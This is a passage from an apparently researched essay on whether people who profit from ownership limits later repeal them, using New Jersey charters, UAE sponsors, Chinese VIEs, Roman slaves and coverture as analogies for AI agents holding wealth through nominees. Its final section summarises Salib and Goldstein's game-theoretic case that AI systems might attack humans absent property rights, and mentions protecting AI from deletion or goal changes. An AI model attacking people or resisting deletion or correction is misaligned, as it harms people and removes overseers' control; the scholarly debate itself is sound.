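Jerneck and Grandy explain the reversal differently. Jerneck argues that higher taxes on railroads made it possible. They reduced corporate taxes from 56% of New Jersey's revenue to 25% in a single year, so politicians could risk offending the holding companies. Grandy attributes the change to the state's economy, which had developed in ways that made the charter business less important. Both explanations suggest that a state's support for its corporate customers depends on how much it needs their money.

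The companies that had profited from the law did not save it. They may not have needed to try very hard, since Delaware had copied it in 1899 and charged lower taxes. Dill, New Jersey's best-known corporate lawyer, was already helping Delaware, the state's main competitor, that year. J. Ernest Smith thanked him in the preface to a handbook on the Delaware law and acknowledged quoting from his book.

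Between 1912 and 1920, annual incorporations in Delaware rose from 1,427 to 5,747, and the state's annual revenue from corporations rose from $168,244 to $1,570,620. New Jersey weakened the Seven Sisters in 1917. *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), a post on a corporate law blog, says the laws were repealed within five years and that New Jersey never recovered.

*Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) likewise presents the Seven Sisters as the cause of an exodus to Delaware, but New Jersey was probably losing ground before then. These are the states' shares of the capital in new combinations, as reported by Jerneck:

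| State | 1895–1904 | 1905–1914 | 1915–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 79.1% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| Delaware | 2.6% | 8.3% | 38.2% |
| New York | 3.7% | 16.3% | 37.1% |

The Seven Sisters were in force for less than two years of the middle period, so New Jersey must have lost much of its share before they took effect, unless a very large part of that decade's combinations came at the end. If so, the holding-company law had fewer new companies to defend it by 1913. Jerneck notes that the figures are too coarse to show whether the Seven Sisters drove companies away or the companies' departure made those laws possible.

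### Did the old limits bring about their own repeal?

*Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context* argues that strict laws in most states created the market for New Jersey's charters, and that competition for this market then led the other states to give up their restrictions. New York and Massachusetts loosened their laws to avoid losing companies. From 1889 to 1915, 22 states passed laws letting corporations own stock in other corporations.

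Canada had its own merger wave between 1909 and 1913, with similar industries and motives, but neither its federal government nor its provinces seriously restricted mergers. Companies had no serious limits to escape, and no province attracted them as New Jersey did. This supports the idea that American limits on mergers caused the states to compete for corporate charters. However, Canadian companies could also get a charter from the federal government, which left less business for the provinces to compete over.

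Most beneficiaries in this case bought a charter in another state, and their home states changed their laws later to keep the business. According to the self-repeal argument, they would instead have organised and persuaded their own legislatures. A sponsor of AI agents might find it much cheaper to buy a charter elsewhere than to lobby in Idaho.

Public opposition to monopoly also persisted. During the same years, 24 states passed antitrust laws, so many legislatures no longer cared who owned the shares but tried to restrict what large companies did with them. If limits on AI ownership are also dropped, rules on liability, disclosure or market power may replace them.

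### Human owners at the end of the chain

The comparison with AI fails in the most important respect, because humans still owned the corporation at the top when New Jersey let one corporation own another. They could elect its directors, collect its dividends and dissolve it. The reform expanded what corporations could legally do, but nobody proposed that a holding company should withhold its profits from its shareholders.

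Rockefeller, the small certificate holders, the promoters and the treasury could all gain from the same law, which made the coalition unusually easy to assemble. A law entitling AI agents to keep some of their earnings would divide the equivalent groups.

The Ohio Supreme Court relied on the same fact when it looked behind the trust. It reasoned that a corporation could no more act against its members' will than a house could act independently of its owner. When the judges set aside the legal fiction, they found people with their own interests and intentions. A court that looked behind an AI agent's nominee might find only software making the decisions, and would have to choose a human to treat as the real owner.

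New Jersey's corporate law had effects in other states because New Jersey corporations could do business there, but the same approach might not work for AI agents. Other states already accepted corporations as legal persons, and the Constitution limited how far they could exclude those chartered in New Jersey. Utah, however, forbids its courts and agencies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. A company with human owners and an AI manager could probably still do business in Utah under another state's charter. An AI that another state had declared a legal person would first have to persuade a Utah court to hear its case.

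## Nominee owners in the Gulf states and China

The Standard Oil trustees did not want to keep the ban on corporate shareholding, because they owned much of what they held in trust. A nominee who only collects a fee should behave differently, since repeal would end his income. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China both barred foreigners from owning certain companies, and in both countries local people held title on the foreigners' behalf. If paid nominees can defend the restrictions that provide their income, there should be evidence of it in these two countries.

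Nominee ownership in the UAE and China offers little evidence that people paid to hold title for others can preserve the rules that pay them. In 2021 the UAE let foreigners own most companies outright, even though many citizens earned fees under the old rule requiring majority local ownership. China still limits foreign ownership in some industries, but nominees there were not living on fees, and the state had its own reasons for keeping the limits.

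### How Emirati sponsors held companies for foreigners

Before the reform, UAE citizens had to own at least 51% of an ordinary "onshore" company, meaning one outside the free zones. Foreigners often got around this by paying a citizen, the local sponsor, to hold shares in trust for them, according to Horizons & Co's *A Subtle Shift in the Court's Approach Towards Nominee Arrangements*. The foreigner put up the money and ran the business. The sponsor might arrange visas and deal with officials, but The In-House Lawyer's *Side Agreements in the UAE* describes such shareholders as "sleeping partners".

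The arrangement needed official company papers that named the citizen as majority owner and private side agreements that gave the foreigner control and most of the profits. Some of this was probably lawful. Mondaq's *The known secret side arrangements* notes that the companies law let shareholders divide profits in a different ratio from their shares.

Suppose a company made $1 million a year. A genuine 51% owner would receive $510,000, but a sponsor with a side agreement might get a $20,000 fee and leave the foreign investor $980,000. Sponsors and investors negotiated fees privately, so the typical fee is hard to determine.

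Some foreigners did not need a nominee owner. For certain licences, mainly professional ones, they could pay a fixed fee to a local service agent, who dealt with the government but owned no part of the business, according to Entrepreneur magazine. An AI agent can't use this method because it can't own the business.

A 2004 law on commercial concealment, often called the Anti-Fronting Law, prohibited helping foreigners run businesses that UAE law closed to them. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company knew of no active enforcement (*Parting ways shareholders dispute post loosening foreign ownership restrictions*), but the law still made a side agreement awkward to show a judge. Read literally, the companies law also voided most side agreements. In a dispute, the sponsor could produce the official documents and the foreigner the private ones, and neither could be sure of winning.

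Sponsors sometimes lost in court. In a 2022 case, a nominee, Mrs Al Herz, told a court in Dubai's financial free zone that she was the beneficial owner, the person really entitled to the asset. Legal Wires (2022) reports that the judge ruled she was not and could not have believed she was. Foreigners with a written agreement and a sympathetic court could therefore get their property back.

### Why the UAE dropped the 51% rule

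A 2020 decree removed the requirement for 51% Emirati ownership or a local agent for most business activities, according to the UAE Government's *Full foreign ownership of commercial companies*. The ownership changes took effect on 1 June 2021. Each emirate drew up its own list of eligible activities, and the law firm Gowling WLG noted that Dubai's first list left out services. Strategic sectors still need official approval.

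Freddie Neve of Asia House, a think tank, says the UAE allowed full foreign ownership of firms because of worsening growth prospects, a shrinking expatriate workforce and competition from Saudi Arabia, which was liberalising its own economy. The economy minister also presented the reform as a way to make the country more competitive, according to The News International's *UAE will allow full foreign ownership of firms beginning June 1*.

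Foreign businesses welcomed the changes, according to The National's *Changes to UAE company law will drive foreign investment, business leaders say*. The Economic Research Forum (2024) expected more people to start companies because they would no longer have to pay for a partner or a complicated ownership structure. These investors had no vote in the UAE, but they could take their money elsewhere. Some emirates had responded to that threat years earlier by creating free zones where foreigners could own 100% of a business.

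It is unclear how hard sponsors fought the change, or whether the state compensated any of them. Neve warned that Emiratis might react badly to losing some of their advantages. But the government legislated by decree, so a sponsor who objected would probably have had to complain in private.

An earlier, more limited reform let qualifying companies be fully foreign-owned but still required them to have a local sponsor or service agent, according to Mondaq's *No restriction to have local shareholder*. This requirement kept a role for nominees and is the sort of concession they would lobby for, though officials may have thought of it themselves. The 2020 decree removed it for most activities.

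Sponsors kept some business anyway:

- The reform did not by itself move shares out of a sponsor's name. Clyde & Co's *UAE Government repeals Anti-Fronting Law* (2024) reports that many nominee schemes were still in place three years later.
- Local authorities can require a certain percentage of Emirati capital or Emirati directors, according to OER Live's *Expats can now have 100% ownership of commercial companies in UAE*.
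- Foreigners still need a local majority owner in some restricted sectors. Using a side agreement there can lead to fines or prison, Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025) warns, even though the UAE repealed the Anti-Fronting Law itself in September 2024.

The UAE is therefore evidence against the prediction that nominees will defend the limits, but weaker evidence than it might seem. The 51% rule lasted a long time, perhaps partly because it served sponsors' interests. The fees were also probably spread across too many sponsors to support a strong lobby. A sponsor who earned $20,000 from one company would, like Olson's farmer, rather let others pay for the campaign. A few firms that each held thousands of companies would have been a stronger lobby.

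### How foreigners invest in Chinese companies they cannot own

China restricts or prohibits foreign ownership in industries on its "negative list", which has included internet services, education and news. Since 2000, Chinese internet companies have raised foreign money through a structure called a variable interest entity (VIE). Strictly speaking, the VIE is the Chinese company at the bottom of it:

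1. Chinese citizens, usually the founders, own the VIE, which holds the licences and runs the restricted business.
2. Foreigners buy shares in a different company, typically in the Cayman Islands, which lists its shares in New York or Hong Kong.
3. The Cayman company owns a subsidiary in China that does not itself operate in a restricted industry.
4. The subsidiary signs contracts with the VIE and its owners. It typically lends money to the VIE, collects the VIE's profits as service fees and gets the right to vote the founders' shares.

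The foreign investors have a claim to the profits without owning any of the restricted company. The contracts try to give them everything except the title, which in one respect reverses the usual nominee's promise.

*Finance Against Law* (Qiao 2023) traces the structure to Sina, a news website that was preparing to sell shares in the United States. The ministry in charge of the internet repeated that foreigners could not invest in the industry, then three days later issued a statement supporting foreign investment. Sina's founders told officials that Chinese investors could not supply enough capital. The ministry then proposed that Sina get around the rule by splitting into a Chinese company and a foreign-listed one that would supply its technology and services.

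By May 2021, 184 of the 261 Chinese companies listed in the United States used VIEs, and they had a combined market value of $2.1 trillion. The legal status of VIEs remained vague. China's highest court declined to invalidate a set of VIE contracts in 2016 but did not declare them lawful.

Unlike Emirati sponsors, founders who hold title to a VIE get most of their reward from shares in the listed company, so they want it to be worth as much as possible. But the limit on foreign ownership also gives them power over their investors, who cannot simply take over the Chinese business if they fall out with its founder.

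### Jack Ma and Alipay

Alipay was the payments business of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was Alipay's majority owner on paper, but contracts gave Alibaba control. Yahoo owned 43% of Alibaba, the Japanese company SoftBank about 30%, and Ma about 25%.

In June 2010 China's central bank announced that payment companies would need a licence. Ma moved Alipay into a company he controlled and, in early 2011, ended the contracts with Alibaba. Yahoo complained that the transfer had happened in August 2010 and that nobody had told it until March 2011. Ma replied that the board and shareholders, including Yahoo and SoftBank, were "fully aware" of the transfer, according to AFP's *Alibaba head rejects Yahoo! protest over pay unit* (2011).

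Ma argued that Alipay had to be entirely Chinese-owned to get the licence. Marbridge Daily's *Jack Ma Addresses Alipay Asset Transfer Controversy* (2011) reports his claim that Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had disagreed with him. The rule was vague enough that Ma might have believed his own argument. But Tencent and other companies obtained licences while keeping their VIEs, and Qiao thinks it more likely that Ma wanted greater control over Alibaba.

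The parties settled in July 2011. If Alipay went public or had a similar liquidity event, Alibaba would receive 37.5% of Alipay's value, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion, according to TechNode's *Yahoo, Alibaba and Softbank come to agreement over Alipay dispute* (2011). The maximum applied once Alipay was worth more than $16 billion, so at a value of $50 billion Alibaba would receive only 12%. Alipay also had to pay Alibaba royalties and 49.9% of its pre-tax income.

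Ma kept the company but had to pay for it. Qiao suggests that Yahoo did not sue because Chinese courts were unlikely to help. Yahoo still had bargaining power because Ma had to keep working with it and SoftBank, which together owned most of Alibaba, and because other Chinese entrepreneurs publicly criticised him for endangering their access to foreign money.

Qiao counts four other reported cases in which founders ignored VIE contracts and took control of the Chinese business, all when they risked losing their positions to foreign investors. Five cases are few among nearly 200 companies, though other disputes may have been settled privately. Most founders apparently honored the contracts even though they had little fear of a court, because their own wealth and reputations depended on the foreign shares.

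### The draft law that looked behind the contracts

In January 2015 China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft law that could have settled whether VIEs were legal. It would have counted control by contract as foreign investment. A company would have been classed as foreign or Chinese by who actually controlled it, so having Chinese citizens hold the shares would no longer have been enough to make it Chinese. Foreigners who used VIEs to enter closed industries would have faced heavy penalties, according to CKGSB's *What's next for the variable interest entity structure*.

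The draft was much kinder to companies with Chinese founders in charge. The law firm Goodwin's *Are VIEs finished* (2015) lists three options the ministry suggested for existing VIEs in restricted industries:

- The company could declare that Chinese investors controlled it and carry on.
- It could ask the ministry to confirm that Chinese investors controlled it and carry on.
- It could apply for a licence, and the ministry would consider who controlled it before deciding.

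None of these would have repealed the limit on foreign ownership. The first two would have legalised the workaround, and lawyers expected companies like Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to benefit, according to GlobalCapital's *China crackdown prompts rethink on VIE structures*. Goodwin predicted that founders would adopt special voting rights to keep control in Chinese hands, which the draft would have rewarded.

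The final Foreign Investment Law, passed in March 2019, left all this out. It does not define control or specify whether contracts count as foreign investment. Chen (2022), in *China's recent regulation of variable interest entity structures*, describes the result as a continuation of the state's "strategic ambiguity".

### Who wanted the ambiguity?

Nobody seems to have documented who lobbied over the 2015 draft. The lawyer Maarten Roos, in *New draft Foreign Investment Law emphasizes national treatment*, suggests that the control provision may be why the draft never became law. Qiao blames a political stalemate between the goals of economic development and state control. Neither Roos nor Qiao identifies a lobby, and the largest Chinese companies had less reason to block the draft than foreign-controlled ones.

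Many influential people profited from VIEs. Morgan Stanley was a lead underwriter for 53 of the 184 companies and Goldman Sachs for 39. Relatives of senior Chinese officials benefited from Alibaba's 2014 share sale. The China Securities Regulatory Commission also had a stake in the system. After the Alipay dispute, it circulated a report warning that invalidating VIEs could leave technology companies short of capital.

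These groups had good reasons to oppose a ban on VIEs but little reason to campaign for open foreign ownership. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu and a member of China's national political advisory body, spoke publicly in 2018 about the policy barriers facing VIE companies. According to China Daily's *What entrepreneurs are saying during the two sessions* (2018), he hoped that Baidu could list its shares in China, ideally with Chinese major shareholders. Letting foreigners own Baidu outright would not have helped him achieve either goal.

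Officials may have benefited from the law's vagueness. A 2026 paper by Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li attributes it partly to rivalry between interest groups within the regulatory agencies and to officials using their positions for private gain (rent-seeking). Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026) reproduces the abstract. A company that officials could declare illegal at any time has a strong incentive to keep them happy, and a clear law in either direction would weaken that incentive.

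The state as a whole also had reasons to leave the legality of VIEs unsettled. Legalising them everywhere would have made the negative list nearly pointless, while banning them would have endangered $2 trillion of shares. Tolerating them brought in foreign capital and let officials intervene when they disliked a deal.

This is a serious problem for the self-repeal argument. The people who made money by getting around China's limit mostly wanted officials to leave the workaround alone, and officials did so for about twenty years.

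### How tolerance narrowed after 2023

Until 2023, a company could list abroad through an offshore structure without approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Rules released that February required companies to file with the CSRC first, but those using a variable interest entity (VIE) could still qualify. In effect, the state brought this workaround to its foreign ownership limits into its filing system while keeping the limits in place.

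VIEs accounted for only 28 of about 470 offshore listings cleared by April 2026 and took much longer to clear than the rest, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Some companies may have avoided the structure for these reasons.

In January 2026, the CSRC began blocking some listings by "red-chip" companies, which are registered offshore but do business in China. Some of these companies use VIEs, while others own their Chinese businesses directly. The change followed Meta's announcement that it had bought Manus, an AI startup whose team had moved from China to Singapore. China has since ordered the companies to undo the $2 billion deal. The Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle 'red-chip' structures* quotes a Beijing lawyer's estimate that the authorities had asked 70% to 80% of applicants for overseas listings to unwind red-chip structures.

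In November the CSRC told law firms that any red-chip company formed after the 2023 rules must move its legal home to China before listing abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). The guidance does not close VIEs that have already listed, so Alibaba and Tencent can apparently keep theirs, which gives them little reason to fight for startups that might compete with them.

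Unwinding a VIE takes six to twelve months and can trigger several taxes. It also depends on the nominee's cooperation. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the AI company Moonshot, is the nominal owner of about 79% of its Chinese business, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent have put more than $2.2 billion into its offshore company, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). If Moonshot moves its legal home to China, those investors will have to negotiate with him over what they get in exchange for their offshore stakes. He also needs their support for the listing, so he may well be reasonable.

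Wealth in VIEs has grown for a quarter of a century without bringing about the repeal of China's limit on foreign ownership, and the state is no longer enthusiastic about VIEs as a workaround.

### Why one limit fell and the other lasted

The UAE's rule covered ordinary onshore businesses, including small ones for which a sponsor's fee was a burden. Free zones helped some of them, but foreigners who disliked the remaining options could go to another country. China's limit applied only to particular industries, and the companies that used VIEs could easily afford the legal fees. The UAE therefore had more to gain from repeal than China, which got much of the foreign money despite its limit.

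Security mattered in both countries. The UAE kept restrictions on foreign ownership in strategic sectors, and China worried about foreign control of its news, data and technology. Legislators who want to stop AI systems from owning property probably see AI ownership as more like foreigners owning newspapers than foreigners owning restaurants. If so, China is the better guide to what they will do, and sponsors of AI agents should expect officials to tolerate nominees for much longer than they would tolerate a bill to repeal the limit on AI ownership.

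Neither the UAE nor China has competitive national elections, so their experience can't show how nominees would fare against an American legislature. American nominees could fund campaigns, testify at hearings and threaten to vote legislators out, so they might be much better at keeping their fees than Emirati sponsors were.

### What an AI's nominee could keep

An AI agent is in a weaker position than the foreign investors in either country. The investors who dealt with Mrs Al Herz won in court. Yahoo could not count on a Chinese court, but it could negotiate as a major shareholder in Ma's own company. An agent can't sue anyone, and it owns nothing that its nominee might want to protect.

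A nominee becomes less trustworthy as the agent saves more of its earnings. In the earlier worked example, the nominee's future fees were worth $500,000. If the agent's wallet contains $400,000, he does better by staying honest and collecting his fees. If it contains $2 million, taking the money is worth four times as much as keeping the job, unless somebody can punish him.

A human sponsor or investor with a contract can provide the missing threat of a lawsuit against the nominee. But a sponsor or investor who has agreed to split the assets with the nominee has no reason to make the nominee return any of them to the agent.

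Foreign investors in VIEs have developed some protections that do not rely heavily on courts, and Qiao describes several of them. Investors choose founders with good reputations, give them a large stake in the offshore company, divide the VIE's shares among several people and demand a veto over important decisions. The equivalents for an AI agent would be:

- a professional nominee who serves many agents and would lose all of them if he robbed one;
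- a fee that rises with the value of the assets, so that the nominee gains from leaving them alone;
- a wallet that needs signatures from three of five unrelated people, as Truth Terminal's council roughly provides;
- a program that limits how much anyone can withdraw in a month.

These arrangements would make theft harder, but the five people who control the wallet could still agree to empty it. The cost of the arrangements would give the sponsor another reason to want a simpler legal form, such as Delaware's AIC.

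Even if a ban on AI ownership were repealed, an AI agent might not get its assets back from its nominee. After the UAE reform, foreigners could own their companies but still had to get the shares from their sponsors, and could end up in court with them over side agreements signed years earlier. Those foreigners had been able to make contracts when they signed, but an AI agent would not have been, so the repeal law would need a provision on whether its earlier agreement with the nominee counted.

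Legislators could use this to win the nominees' support. If the new law applied only to property that agents acquired after it passed, nominees would lose their future fees but might keep what they already held. A nominee with $2 million in his name and $450,000 of fee income at stake would accept that trade, provided no sponsor or investor had a claim on the $2 million. The agent would gain legal rights but lose all of its savings.

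## Legal limits on property for slaves and married women

Roman law gave slaves' earnings to their owners, and the law in England and the United States before the mid-nineteenth century gave most married women's earnings to their husbands. Slaves had none of the choices open to foreign investors in the UAE and China, and these married women had few of them. Those investors could take their money elsewhere, and some won lawsuits against their nominees.

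The comparison with AI agents covers only whether the people who profited wanted the limits relaxed, and how far. It implies nothing about the moral standing of AI systems. Taking the earnings of slaves and wives wronged them, regardless of who gained.

Slave owners often wanted their slaves to do business but rarely wanted the law to let the slaves keep the money. Husbands' behavior is harder to explain, because all-male legislatures eventually gave wives real control of their own property.

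### How Roman slaves ran businesses they did not own

Under Roman law a slave could own nothing, and anything he acquired belonged to his owner. But many owners set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to manage. It could include cash, tools, land, ships and other slaves. In practice the slave treated the fund as his own, but the owner legally owned it and could take it back.

Merchants had little reason to give credit to slaves, whom they could not effectively sue. Roman magistrates therefore let creditors sue the slave's owner, but normally only up to the value of the fund. The owner could owe more if he had authorised the deal, put the slave in charge of the business concerned or received some of the proceeds.

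Suppose an owner gives a slave 10,000 sesterces, and the slave buys olive oil on credit for 15,000.

- If the slave sells the oil for 20,000, he pays the merchant and the fund grows to 15,000, all of which belongs to the owner.
- If the oil sinks with the ship, the merchant can sue the owner but recovers only the 10,000 in the fund.
- If the oil sinks and the slave also owed his owner 2,000, the owner can deduct that first, which leaves the merchant with 8,000.

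An owner who knew that the slave was trading with the fund could lose this priority and have to share the trading assets with the other creditors. He also could not avoid liability by emptying the fund when creditors appeared, because a court would count what he had dishonestly removed as part of it.

This arrangement benefited slave owners, who collected the profits, limited their losses and did not have to supervise every sale. The owner of a Delaware AIC would be in a similar position, with a liability shield and a claim to all the profits.

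Many owners also rewarded hard work by letting slaves buy their freedom out of the peculium, although that money legally belonged to the owner already. The owner got years of extra effort and could use the payment to buy another slave. Freed slaves often still owed their former owner services.

Slave owners sometimes gave up their claim to a slave's earnings, but they did it one slave at a time and chose the price. They did not need a law that let all slaves keep what they earned. Similarly, a sponsor who found that an AI agent worked better with its own money could let it spend a tenth of its earnings on its own projects and withdraw that permission at any time.

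The peculium appears in the comedies of Plautus, from around 200 BC, and Justinian's lawyers were still setting out its rules in the 530s AD. Slaves therefore ran businesses for more than seven centuries without gaining any general right to the proceeds. Of all the comparisons, this is the longest-lasting example of people managing wealth without being entitled to it, and those who profited from the arrangement seem to have been content with it.

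### Coverture and the first married women's property acts

*Women's Rights and Development* (Fernández, 2011) quotes the jurist William Blackstone on English common law, under which "the husband and wife are one person in law". Under this doctrine, called coverture, the one person was in effect the husband. A wife's personal possessions became his to sell or give away. She kept title to her land, but he managed it and took the profits. He was also entitled to her wages, and she could not make contracts without his consent.

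Women became subject to the limit when they married. Single women could own property and make contracts on nearly the same terms as men, according to *Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt, 2009).

Rich families could get around the limits on married women's property. A father could give property to trustees for his married daughter's benefit, and the English Court of Chancery would protect it from her husband. The trustees were nominees, but they were much safer than an AI agent's nominee because a court would enforce the wife's interest. A woman who earned wages in a mill could not afford such a trust.

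Legislators dismantled coverture in stages:

| Year | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Mississippi | Wives could own property, including slaves, in their own names, but husbands managed the slaves and took the profits of their labour |
| 1848 | New York | A wife kept what she owned at marriage or later received from others, and her husband's creditors could not take it |
| 1860 | New York | Wives gained control of their own earnings |
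| 1870 | England | Wives could keep their earnings and small inheritances |
| 1882 | England | Wives could own and control property much as single women did |

By 1920, every state except Arizona, Florida, Louisiana and New Mexico had given wives control of both their property and their earnings, according to *It was not so long ago that married women had no property*.

Several of the early American laws were mainly about debt. A financial panic in 1837 had ruined many families, particularly in the South, and Fernández explains that legislators wanted to keep a wife's property away from her husband's creditors. Suppose a storekeeper owed $10,000 and his wife had inherited $6,000. Under coverture the cash became his and his creditors could take all of it, but an early property act let the household keep it. If the act also left him in charge of the money, as Mississippi's did with a wife's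 slaves, he gave up very little.

This part of the history supports the self-repeal argument. Husbands profited from the old rule, but it exposed the family's wealth to their creditors, so they had a reason to relax it. They could protect that wealth by giving wives title without much control. Similarly, a sponsor of AI agents who was close to bankruptcy would probably welcome a law that put the agents' assets beyond his creditors' reach but left him in control of the agents.

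But creditor protection does not explain the later laws. As Fernández points out, a husband who only wanted to protect the family's assets had no need to let his wife control her own earnings, write contracts or keep custody of the children.

### Why did men give up control?

Male legislators who answered to male voters passed most of these reforms, decades before women could vote in national elections. Three economic studies offer explanations of how the men benefited.

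In *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, Geddes and Lueck (2001) argue that coverture became too wasteful. A wife who could not keep her earnings had little reason to acquire skills or work hard. As markets grew and skills became more valuable, the household lost more from this arrangement, until the husband was better off letting his wife own the results of her work. Using data on American states from 1850 to 1920, they found that states with more city dwellers, more wealth per person and more girls and women in school were more likely to pass laws giving wives these rights.

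This mechanism would help the self-repeal argument most, because it means that someone who takes all of another's earnings can gain by taking less. But it fits the period poorly. Few married women worked for wages. Fernández puts the share at under 3% for white wives aged 30 to 40 in 1880. Doepke and Tertilt cite a study by Evan Roberts, which found that more women worked in the states without the new laws. He also did not find that the laws caused more women to take jobs.

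In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a man wants rights for other men's wives but not for his own. His daughter will be another man's wife, and he wants her to have some power over her husband. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people. The model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so if other men's wives have more power, they will educate their children better, and his children will find better-educated spouses. When the return to education is low, he prefers to keep his power at home. Once the return passes a certain threshold, he votes to give all wives rights, including his own.

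Their evidence is mostly about timing. Between 1800 and 1900, the average number of children per American woman fell from almost seven to about 3.5, and the share of children in primary school rose from under half in 1840 to nearly all. In England, the share of children aged five to fourteen in school rose from under 10% in 1850 to about 70% by the end of the century. Political debates in both countries also shifted from the rights of husbands towards the needs of children. These changes fit the model, but so much changed in the nineteenth century that they would also fit several other explanations.

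Fernández's model, published in its final form in 2014, relies only on fathers' concern for their daughters. In it, coverture works like a tax on a father's gifts to his daughter. If he leaves her $2,000, her husband controls it. As families become richer and have fewer children, this tax eventually costs a father more than he gains from controlling his own wife's property.

She tested the model on the same period and found that states where families had fewer surviving children reformed earlier, even after allowing for lasting differences between states. Wealth almost never had a significant effect. A study she cites of the US Congress in 1997 and 1998 makes the role of daughters more plausible. It found that, among members with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues.

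Fernández also objects that if men mainly wanted better-educated children, they could have made school compulsory, which they did in the same period. Doepke and Tertilt answer that schooling works better with an involved mother, so men might have wanted both. Trusts pose a problem for Fernández's own theory, because the fathers with the most to leave could already use them to protect their daughters from sons-in-law, and so should have needed the reform least.

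Fernández also found that states with community property, a system more favorable to wives from the start, tended to reform later. Three of the four states that had not reformed by 1920 used it. A partial improvement seems to have reduced the pressure for full reform, and Delaware's AIC might have the same effect for AI.

An AI company has no equivalent of a father's concern for his daughters, so the strongest of these motives is missing. It might still want its rivals' best models to be free to come and work for it while its own models had to stay. A company with weak models might gain overall from a law that freed all models. This is the closest AI parallel to a father's divided interest, but I don't expect it to lead most companies to support such a law, because the leading companies have the most to lose and the most money to spend on lobbying.

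### What women won for themselves

The three studies focus on what men stood to gain from women's rights, which could suggest that women simply waited for them. *Why did women obtain rights?*, Festival Economia's description of a talk on the fertility explanation, says that men mostly granted these rights rather than women winning them.

But women campaigned for these laws for decades. Ernestine Rose began collecting signatures for a married women's property bill in New York in 1836, twelve years before the state passed one. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony pressed for the 1860 law that extended it. In England, Caroline Norton's pamphlets described how her husband had taken her earnings and her children, and Barbara Leigh Smith organised petitions in 1856 that gathered about 26,000 signatures. A national committee then lobbied Parliament from 1868 until the 1882 Act passed.

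Doepke and Tertilt present their account as the "supply" side of the story and acknowledge that historians give the women's movement a larger role. The two sides are hard to separate, because a state with small families and good schools may have had fathers who worried about their daughters, but it probably also had more educated women with time to organise. Even if men's interests decided when a bill could pass, someone still had to write it and keep reintroducing it.

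The more credit women's campaigns deserve for these reforms, the less the reforms support the self-repeal argument, which relies entirely on the people who profit. Many such people had been content with coverture for centuries.

### Slaveholders who fought to keep the limit

Doepke, Tertilt and Voena (2012) warn that the usual explanations for the end of slavery, such as the threat of violence, mostly do not fit women's rights. Those who benefited from American slavery showed little sign of wanting to give it up.

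In 1860 fewer than 400,000 Americans owned nearly four million people, whose market value was roughly $3 billion. On Olson's account, a group that large should be hard to organise, but each owner had a lot at stake. The average holding was worth over $7,000, many years' pay for a labourer, and the largest planters owned hundreds of people. Slaveholders also held much of the political power in their states. In 1850 they won a federal law that forced free states to return people who had escaped. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to stop slavery spreading, eleven states left the Union.

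The Civil War and a constitutional amendment ended slavery in the United States. Enslaved people did much to bring this about. Hundreds of thousands fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black men, many of them former slaves, served in its army.

Southern legislators were even warier than Roman ones about what slaves could do. Several states made it illegal for owners to let slaves find their own work in exchange for part of their wages. Some owners did it anyway because it was profitable. Slaveholders as a class feared that such independence would lead to revolt, but an individual slaveholder might think his own slave posed no danger. AI companies could easily divide in the same way over how much freedom to give their agents.

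Britain ended colonial slavery without a civil war, but Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million, around 40% of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The planters no longer had enough power to save slavery, but they could still get a very high price for giving it up.

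The defenders of slavery lost to the kind of campaign that Olson thought difficult to organise. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833, and most of them had no money at stake. Moral conviction can evidently mobilise a large public, but on AI personhood most of the visible conviction so far supports the bans.

### Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI entitlement

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make the fullest case for letting AI systems keep what they earn. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that contract, property and tort rights would give capable AI systems a reason not to attack humans. Their argument requires only that AI systems have goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

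The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if they had left each other alone.

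Courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for some computing power, but they could not enforce a peace treaty, because no court would be left after a successful attack. If each small deal is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 deals earn each side 5,001 points, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Contract rights make these deals possible. Property rights stop the AI's owner from confiscating the proceeds, and tort rights stop humans from extorting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

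Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals. This is true only if the discount is small. If each side values the next deal 0.1% less than the current one, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 points, and attacking is the better choice. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the two sides would need more than about 167 deals a year. Software can trade much faster than that, so they may easily meet this condition, but a few large deals a year at this value would not be enough. Salib told AXRP that the model was very simple and that several of its assumptions would be false in the real world.

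Contracts do not guarantee peace, because attacking first is still the sensible choice if each side expects the other to attack. The rights therefore also have to signal that humans intend to trade.

They reject a more modest package that would only protect AI systems from deletion or unwanted changes to their goals. Humans would bear the whole cost of such protections and could save money by dropping them later, so the AI systems would have little reason to trust the promise.

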